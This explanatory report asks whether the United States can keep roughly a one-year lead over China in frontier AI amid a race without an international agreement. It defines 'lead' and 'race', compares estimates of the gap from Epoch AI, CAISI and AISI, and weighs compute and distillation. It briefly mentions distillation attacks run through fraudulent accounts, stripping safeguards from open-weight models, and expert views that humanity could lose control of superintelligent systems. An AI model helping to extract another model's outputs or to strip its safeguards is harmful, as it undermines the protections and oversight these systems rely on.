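# Can a one-year lead in frontier AI coexist with a US-China race when no international agreement limits it?

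## What counts as a clear lead, and what counts as a race?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The leading American developers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) placed ahead on almost every assessment of general capability. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Most estimates from late 2026 put the Chinese companies six to nine months behind. The two governments have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement limits what either side may develop.

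People often disagree about whether one country or company could stay about a year ahead while both sides hurry and no international agreement limits them. They disagree before they discuss any facts, because they mean different things by "ahead" and "race".

### Chips, copying and open models

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by passing large amounts of data through specialised chips, and the developer needs more chips to run the finished model for customers. The processing power of these chips is called compute. American companies and their allies make the best AI chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China through export controls. In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that talent, data and clever algorithms all matter, but that a developer short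 of chips cannot make use of them.

A developer that is behind can also learn from the one in front. The best-known method is distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering from scratch how to get such answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and calls the practice a "distillation attack". OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's r1 model of January 2025, but *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed no evidence to the public.

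Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the models, including by removing their safeguards. Chinese companies have often released their models this way, though Anthropic sees signs that they now prefer to keep their best ones private. Publication matters most to the size of a lead when the front-runner does it, because every follower would then have the leading model on the same day.

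### What "a year ahead" measures

A lead in AI is usually a length of time. Pick a level of capability, note the date on which the leader reached it, note the date on which the rival reached it, and subtract:

lead at level *c* = (date the follower reaches *c*) − (date the leader reaches *c*)

Anthropic uses "lead" this way when it imagines the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In that scenario, American companies release a model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

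Nobody knows the size of a lead until a rival has matched the leading model. If a model comes out in January and no rival has matched it by October, the lead is at least nine months, and it may turn out to be ten or thirty. The size also depends a good deal on which model the lead is measured from. When r1 appeared, it matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that the lead was gone. But OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks earlier, so Goldstein and Salib could still describe the best Chinese system as a generation behind.

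The other is that a lead in time is a different quantity from a lead in capability. If capability rises by *g* points a year, a lead of *L* years equals *g* × *L* points. If progress doubles in speed and the lead stays at twelve months, the gap in capability doubles. This is why some writers expect short leads to matter a great deal. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors (a process known more generally as recursive self-improvement). He thought that a few months might then separate systems at roughly human level from systems well above it.

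One way to judge whether a lead is clear is to ask what its holder could do with the time. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), supposed that making an advanced system controllable takes six months and can only be done once the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this work loses first place, perhaps to a less careful rival. If the rival's pace doesn't change, a developer that starts twelve months ahead finishes the work six months ahead, while one that starts three months ahead finishes three months behind. Aschenbrenner similarly compared a two-year lead, parts of which the holder could "cash in" for safety, with a two-month lead, which he thought left no margin at all.

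In this report, a clear lead is one of about twelve months or more, and a narrow margin is one of a few months or less, which a single release could reverse. The twelve-month threshold is a convention. It falls at the bottom of Anthropic's range and between Aschenbrenner's two figures. Most estimates of the present gap fall in the grey zone between a narrow margin and a clear lead.

The value of a clear lead is much harder to judge, and it depends on how far the technology goes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. People in the "dominance" camp expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and expect its owners to control it. They also think that once AI does AI research, any gap will grow by itself, so even a small lead at the right moment could become impossible to close. On that view, twelve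 months is far more than enough. People in the "extinction" camp agree about the speed but expect humanity to lose control of such systems, so a lead is useful only as time to solve the control problem or stop development. People in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning economics or geopolitics. A year's lead would then be something like a year's lead in any other important industry, which is lucrative but which competitors can survive without.

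### Two meanings of "race"

In ordinary speech, a race is often a close contest. Aschenbrenner has this meaning in mind when he contrasts a "tight race" with a "healthy lead", and so do the many people who ask whether the United States and China are "neck and neck". By this definition, a clear lead cannot coexist with a race, because a one-year margin is not narrow. No fact about chips, spies or treaties could change that answer, which is a good sign that it comes from the definition alone.

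The more useful meaning of "race" concerns motive. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote, "A race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another." He added that this does not require a second project, since a developer can race if it doesn't know that it has no competitors.

His example was the atomic bomb, which he thought the Allies would have built more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. The chronology supports him, because fear of a German bomb still drove the Americans after Germany had decided against an all-out effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler made that decision in June 1942, after the armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists had told him that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

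On this definition, whether there is a race does not depend on how close the contest is, but the severity of the race does. Bostrom measured severity by how far competitors put speed before safety. He wrote that it is influenced by how close the contest is, how much depends on capability and how much on luck, how many competitors there are, whether they are trying different approaches, how far they want the same things, and what they believe about all of these. Beliefs matter here because a company that is a year ahead but thinks it is a month ahead will behave like a company that is a month ahead. That mistake would be easy to make, since rivals do not publish what they have in the laboratory and the true length of a lead becomes clear only in retrospect.

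*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, departs from Bostrom's wording by tying the race dynamic to several projects being close to success. Bostrom mentions only the fear of being overtaken, which applies to whoever is in front. The developer behind fears being left so far back that it never recovers. In this report, a race therefore means a contest in which at least one side speeds up, or takes less care, for fear of being overtaken or left behind.

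This definition does not count every ambitious competitor as a racer. A company that hurries because it wants the revenue, or because its engineers enjoy the work, is not racing unless it would slow down or take more care if its rivals disappeared. The main problem is that this test is difficult to run, because a company that wanted to move fast anyway has a strong incentive to name a rival as the cause.

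Under the broader meaning, a clear lead and a race can coexist, and whether they do is a factual question. A lead arguably gives its holder more reason to race. Goldstein and Salib imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who discovers that he has started at the 9.5-mile mark should probably run, because he will almost certainly win. Two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to call the race off. Goldstein and Salib used the analogy to argue that countries at parity should cooperate, but it also includes a case in which one runner has a clear lead and still has reason to race.

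They also conceded that AI development, unlike a footrace, has no fixed end point, which makes a large lead less reassuring. A head start of nine and a half miles settles a ten-mile race, but it is much less decisive if nobody knows how long the course is. The leader then has no date after which it can stop worrying about being overtaken.

### Leads between countries and leads between developers

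So far, "the leader" has sometimes meant a country and sometimes a company. A country can have a lead even when none of its companies has much of a lead over the others. Before r1, as Goldstein and Salib described it, the United States seemed comfortably ahead of China while at least four American companies shared the frontier.

A national lead can also outlast any one company's lead. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead of Google, but Aschenbrenner noted that Google was competing seriously about a year and a half later. OpenAI had lost most of its advantage to another American company, so the gap between the United States and China need not have changed.

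The table below compares the two kinds of lead. "Between developers" here means between the front-runner and its nearest rival in the same country.

| | Clear lead between developers | Narrow margin between developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear lead between countries** | One company is a year ahead of everyone. It can slow down without losing first place, at least for a while, though it may not know this. | Several companies in one country are within months of each other, and the other country is a year behind. The immediate pressure to hurry is domestic. |
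| **Narrow margin between countries** | One company stands well clear at home, with a foreign rival just behind. The pressure comes from abroad. | Several companies in both countries are within months of each other. Each faces pressure from home and abroad at once. |

The most important cell is the top right, where a country has a clear lead but its companies still race, mainly against each other. An American company that paused for six months to do safety work would lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. People might well blame China for the haste in this case, even though most of the pressure would come from domestic competitors.

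Races between firms lack some of the dangers of races between governments. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that the latter could increase global instability and make war between great powers more likely. The two kinds of race also call for different remedies, because a US law can bind every company in the United States but none in China.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's paper is a good test of these distinctions because it uses several at once. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. In the other, they have done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the two sides are "neck-and-neck". Anthropic argues that the close contest would be bad for safety because companies in both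 countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The same paper warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Anthropic instead expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, as in the Trump administration's action plan "Winning the AI Race". If Anthropic is right that there is no such line, a 12-24 month lead ends the neck-and-neck race but not the competition, because the leader still has a position to defend and the follower still has a reason to try to catch up.

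The paper also divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political resilience during the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers the first the most important but acknowledges that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. A country could therefore be a year ahead in model capability but level or behind in using the models in its factories and armies. From here on, "lead" means the lead in capability unless otherwise noted.

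In Anthropic's good scenario, "a small number of AI labs" are at the frontier, all of them American, and China is a year or two behind. This is the top right-hand cell of the table above. The paper's case that a close race erodes caution relies on Chinese companies being close behind. But close competition between American companies should erode caution too, and the good scenario gives no reason to expect those companies to be far apart. Anthropic is also one of them, and would gain commercially from the controls it recommends. None of this makes it wrong about China, but a 12-24 month national lead could arrive just as Anthropic hopes and still reduce racing much less than a reader might expect.

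### Eight possible worlds

Anthropic's scenarios vary mainly in what American policymakers do. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. Does AI progress lead to superintelligence, or does it stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in some fields and weak in others? Are breakthroughs hard or easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using and imitating what others invent?

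| World | How far AI goes | Catching up | China | The American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A struggle to arrive first, with perhaps a narrow window for the winner |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Alone at the frontier |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Any advantage may be short-lived |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A fleeting period alone in front |
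| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding contest of innovation, for lower stakes |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | No lasting monopoly; the contest is over spreading systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | First to innovate, quickly copied |

A lasting clear lead alongside a race with China is most plausible in Worlds One and Five, where China is trying to reach the frontier and copying is hard. In Worlds Three and Seven, where copying is easy, a one-year lead would be hard to keep. The even-numbered worlds have no race with China by definition, though American companies might still be racing one another. Whether a clear lead can last during a race with China therefore depends a good deal on the second axis, the ease of copying, which gets less attention in public debate than China's intentions do.

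Sullivan and Feldman acknowledged that yes-or-no answers are crude, and each axis could be a sliding scale. China might, for example, invest moderately and follow closely. The axes are also linked, because export controls can make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up is. They also expected World Two to be unstable. If the United States reached superintelligence, they wrote, China would probably start racing "overnight". So the fact that a follower isn't racing now is weak evidence about what it would do once the lead became alarming.

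Their third axis concerns China alone, which causes a difficulty in World Two. They suggested that the United States could "more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint" there, pacing its development so that safety work keeps up. (Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.) But several competing US companies train the models, and somebody would have to get all of them to slow down together.

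### Kinds of restraint

Restraint is unilateral when one party chooses to slow down without a promise from anyone else. A company or a country can do this, but they have very different amounts of time to use. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matched plans for making AI safe to the political will behind them. In these plans, a leading company acting alone has two to nine months of lead, and an effort backed by the US government has one to three years. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years.

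The first two figures differ so much because one measures a company's lead and the other a country's. A company's lead is its distance from its nearest competitor, which may well be in the same city, while the national lead is the distance to China. No American company can use the national lead by slowing down alone, because its domestic rivals would overtake it before China did. Using that lead takes coordination within the US, through a law, a government order or a bargain among the companies. Beijing would still see the slowdown as unilateral, since China has promised nothing, but for the American companies it is a collective agreement, with the usual worry that somebody will cheat.

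A bilateral agreement would add a Chinese commitment to the American one. Sullivan and Feldman considered a mutual restraint agreement plausible in World One but fragile, because the two sides distrust each other, would struggle to check compliance, and could gain a great deal by breaking it and racing ahead.

A multilateral agreement would also include other states, and such agreements can have quite different aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, proposed terms under which companies in several countries would reach comparable capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. A deal like his would deliberately remove the clear lead.

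When no international agreement limits the race, bilateral and multilateral restraint are missing, but a front-runner could still slow down alone, and a government could still slow all of its own companies.

The title question therefore contains three separate questions. Can a lead of about a year arise while the other side is trying to prevent it? Can it last, given distillation, theft, published research and anything else the follower can use? And is it safe without an agreement, meaning that the leader would use the time for caution and the country behind would tolerate the lead? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The dominance camp would say yes to the first two, at least once AI builds AI, but the prospect of such a lasting lead might be the very reason the country behind refuses to accept it.

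## How far ahead are the leaders now?

Estimates usually put the gap between China and the United States at six to nine months, but they vary considerably, and some widely quoted figures seem to show almost no gap. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap, so it helps to go through one measurement in detail.

### Counting the months

The most thorough comparison of the two countries comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

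To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI does the following:

1. Take the score of the best Chinese model on that day.
2. Find the last date on which the best American model scored no higher than that. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
3. Count the time between the two dates.

In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score had passed that level in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored about 147, so China was eight months behind.

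Epoch AI repeated this measurement for every day since 2023 and found an average lead of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lead peaked just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, then 14 months old. The model data end in December 2025, so the seven-month average that people still quote is about a year out of date.

A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. China will therefore look closer in the week after a big Chinese release than in the week before. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian was puzzled that commentators kept describing China as "catching up" over the past year while evaluations kept finding it months behind. The timing of releases may help explain this, because each one closes some of the gap, which then widens again until the next.

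The scores are also uncertain. The interval around Qwen3-Max's score runs from about 140 to 153, and frontier scores take most of a year to rise that much. An estimated lag of "eight months" for a single model on a single day is therefore much less precise than the figure suggests.

### The estimates of 2026

The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. The method comes from exam marking, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

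p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability pulls ahead. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

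The next Chinese model did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Beijing's Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. But a lag should be measured from the first model to reach a level, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed GPT-5.2's score on Epoch's index in November. The lag might therefore be seven months.

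CAISI is part of the US government and describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, so an outside check on its findings is useful. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), offers a partial one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber, so the two institutes agree where their tests overlap.

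AISI had found a wider gap, of six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But it warned that the narrowing might not last, because two American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in cyber ability that open models had yet to match. A later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, fits that warning. It put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Barry used Epoch's cyber index and AISI used its own tasks, so the two estimates don't establish a trend.

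The newest figures, from November 2026, are also the vaguest. Dan Wang, in an essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says American developers lead by six to nine months but gives no method. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months and compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. That comparison probably draws on Barry's work, in which case it supports a claim about cyber, not AI in general.

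Industry forecasts imply a similar range. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?* reports an exchange from that month in which Z.ai's founder expected a Chinese model to match it before the end of the year, and Elon Musk expected one in the first quarter of 2027. The first forecast would mean a lag of about six months, and the second a lag of seven to nine months.

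| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many fields | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
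| Barry | Second half of 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | American and Chinese developers, no method given | 6–9 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

These estimates are not fully independent, since later writers often start from Epoch's seven-month estimate. Some also compare open-weight models with closed ones as a stand-in for comparing China with the United States. This works because nearly all of the leading Chinese models have been open. If Chinese companies begin to keep their best models private, this comparison will make China look further behind than it is.

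### Three per cent and eight months

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", at 2.7%. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* notes that this is a percentage, not a length of time. China Daily's figure of 3% probably comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October 2026. On the LiveBench benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The gap had been 9% in May.

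The gap between two models' test scores can be a poor guide to how far one lags the other in time when the test has become too easy. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Looking only at the mathematics would make the gap seem closed, because GPT-5.5 could not score any higher.

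Models with high scores also look closer when compared by score than by points lost. On LiveBench, DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic fell 16.6 short, so the "3% gap" in scores also means that DeepSeek lost 14% more points.

A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. An ECI score of 150 is only 10% below one of 167, but the record score took about a year to rise that far. If Epoch had added 1,000 to every score, the same year of progress would be a gap of 1.5%. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score on that particular test has been rising.

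The choice of test matters at least as much. Ahmed cited an intelligence index run by the company Artificial Analysis, which gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. That is a gap of 28%, about a month after the headlines about a 3% gap. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared three ways of tracking the frontier and found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold between them. Stanford's index reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times, while American models set every record on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025.

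### Held-back models, familiar tests and uneven skills

Epoch and CAISI both date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. Its author adds two months for this, which would turn Epoch's seven into about nine. (The same article thinks the lag would be 13–14 months if Chinese developers could not draw on American work, through distillation and in other ways.)

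OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag behind o3 is almost four months longer when counted from the announcement than from the release.

The two-month correction is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. It would shrink, or even change sign, if Chinese companies became more secretive than American ones. The release date matters for customers and hackers, who can't use a model before then. But for recursive self-improvement the internal date matters more, because a developer can use a new model for its own research long before selling it.

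Training for particular tests makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is. There are at least three estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 was. CAISI calculated a lag of about two months from the results that DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. CAISI's own tests, some of which DeepSeek could not have seen, showed a lag of eight months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

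American companies do this too. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, companies commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. SPAR found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. Deliberate cheating by Chinese companies is therefore unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. A better explanation might be that a company with fewer chips concentrates on a few valuable skills and the tests that measure them. Interconnects thinks GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals.

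Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark, even a sound one, is informative only for a particular era of AI. A fixed set of tests will eventually show the gap closing whatever happens at the frontier, because the leaders reach the maximum score first and can't go higher while the others catch up.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which arrived in July 2026, best illustrates how uneven the gap is. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, however, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35, though it beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

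A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test with 41 software vulnerabilities, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. Arena's voters and the two institutes could both be right, because designing an attractive web page is a different skill from carrying out a long attack without help.

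Agentic coding, meaning long programming jobs that a model does largely by itself, is less clearly on one side of this divide. According to ChinaTalk, it is the area where China is closest to the United States. But CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Coding matters especially because AI research is mostly software work, so a lead in coding could contribute to a lead in every other area of AI.

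None of these lags accounts for price. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was five months behind Opus 4.5 but about 45 times cheaper on these tasks, and many users would gladly accept that lag for the lower price.

### What a month of lead is worth

AI is improving faster than it was, so a lag of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. A country that stayed seven months behind before and after the change would have seen its gap in points almost double. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature have improved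 by only six points a year.

The record score was 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. No model had beaten GPT-5 by September 2025, so a rival exactly a year behind Astra would have scored about 150.

Another way to convert months into capability uses time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months means that the leader's models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

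2^(*L*/*d*)

From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months. More recent estimates, including the one that scaling01 cites, are closer to four months. The table shows what various lags would mean at each doubling time. It also shows what a rival's ECI score would be if the leader were at 167 and progress were a steady 15 points a year.

| Lag | Rival's ECI score | Leader's task length, doubling every 7 months | Leader's task length, doubling every 4 months |
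|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 164.5 | 1.2 times the rival's | 1.4 times the rival's |
| 4 months | 162 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 158 | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 9 months | 156 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 12 months | 152 | 3.3 times | 8 times |

At the faster rate, a seven-month lead represents slightly more progress than a twelve-month lead did at the slower rate. Measured that way, the United States may already have the advantage a clear lead would have given it a few years ago. Twelve months would still be better for some purposes, because the safety work in Bostrom's example would take six months at either rate.

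The steady 15 points a year is also a simplification, because records move in jumps. Epoch AI calculated that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, but only four months behind. At 14 or 15 points a year, eight points should take six or seven months. The lag was probably shorter because the leaders had just made a large jump. A jump widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes, so it can understate the gap in capability soon after a breakthrough.

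### First place among the American companies

In September 2026, the two best American developers scored 167 and 165 on the ECI. At 15 points of progress a year, the leader was about seven weeks ahead, well within a narrow margin.

The lead has also changed hands at least four times in about 17 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from OpenAI at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back a little over two weeks later, according to the dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. Google led again in November with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI had retaken the lead with Astra by September 2026. Which company leads can also depend on the test, since the American leader in Ahmed's Artificial Analysis figures was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

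The ranking of Chinese models has been no more stable. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far. DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it by April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tasks in July.

The US lead over China has been much steadier than any one American company's lead over the others. In September 2026, the leading company would probably have lost first place to another American company if it had paused for two months. It would have had to pause for about six months or more to lose first place to a Chinese company, assuming that Chinese companies kept up their pace without a newer American model to learn from.

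## What could widen the lead to a year?

If China is six to nine months behind, the United States needs another three to six months to reach a one-year lead. A larger advantage in compute could widen the gap that much, as could recursive self-improvement if it helps the front-runner more than the follower.

### Thirteen months from sixteen times the compute

The most useful estimate of what compute is worth comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk describes it, the estimate has three steps:

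1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation gives Chinese developers about 6.5 of those months back. IFP based this figure on evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with r1, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce.

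That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured.

The second step is easy to check. Multiply a developer's compute by the efficiency of its algorithms to get its "effective compute", and suppose that this grows by a factor of *G* each year at the frontier. If a follower has the same algorithms but the leader has *R* times as much compute, the follower will reach the leader's present level after

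lead in months = 12 × ln *R* ÷ ln *G*

For 16 times the compute to be worth 13 months, *G* has to be about 13. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 11 to 14 a year, so IFP's conversion roughly fits these estimates.

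That estimate is imprecise, though. Epoch AI's range for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, which would make a sixteenfold advantage equivalent to 10 to 17 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with one to two years, and at that rate a sixteenfold advantage would equal at least 14 months.

The formula also assumes that new algorithms reach both countries at the same time. If they took six months to reach China, the lead would grow by about two and a half months. Some ideas spread about that quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also noted that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, but it doubted that such spillovers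 were large enough to make up for a big shortage of compute.

IFP's third step is much less certain. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is not the main source of Chinese progress, although a stronger model's outputs are a good way to get a new reasoning model started. If that is right, cutting off distillation would not add 6.5 months to the US lead. Either the compute advantage was never worth 13 months, or Chinese developers make up the difference in ways that are harder to block.

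ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China would be 13–14 months behind if it could not fast-follow. The estimate adds slightly more than IFP's 6.5 months to the measured lag of six to seven months, because followers also benefit from stolen secrets, published techniques and training data that gets cheaper with time. ChinaTalk took most of that addition from IFP, so the two estimates are not independent. The total also seems to leave out the two months that ChinaTalk adds elsewhere for models that American companies hold back, which would bring it to 15–16 months.

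An August IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gives the United States ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven, for a total of 15. At *G* = 13, a tenfold compute advantage accounts for only 11 of those months, so either the other four come from something else, such as better algorithms, or one of the inputs is wrong. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the present gap at three to six months. It quotes an estimate from Saif Khan, a co-author of the IFP report, that the gap could almost double without distillation, which would still be less than a year.

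IFP and ChinaTalk estimate that the lead would be a year or more without fast-following, and Khan estimates somewhat less than a year. These estimates share much of their evidence, and an error in IFP's view of distillation would affect nearly all of them.

### Seven, eleven or sixteen times

Published figures for the American compute advantage range from about three to 100, mostly because they count different things.

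The lower figures usually cover whole countries. Dan Wang, in his Freedom Frequency essay, gives the United States about seven times China's capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Both totals include chips used to serve customers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national ratio at nine.

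IFP's ratio of 16 compares only the leading developers in each country. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* mistakenly repeats it as a ratio between the two countries, which probably overstates the national advantage. The figure of 11 that Anthropic cites comes from a study of the advantage the United States would have if it tightened its controls.

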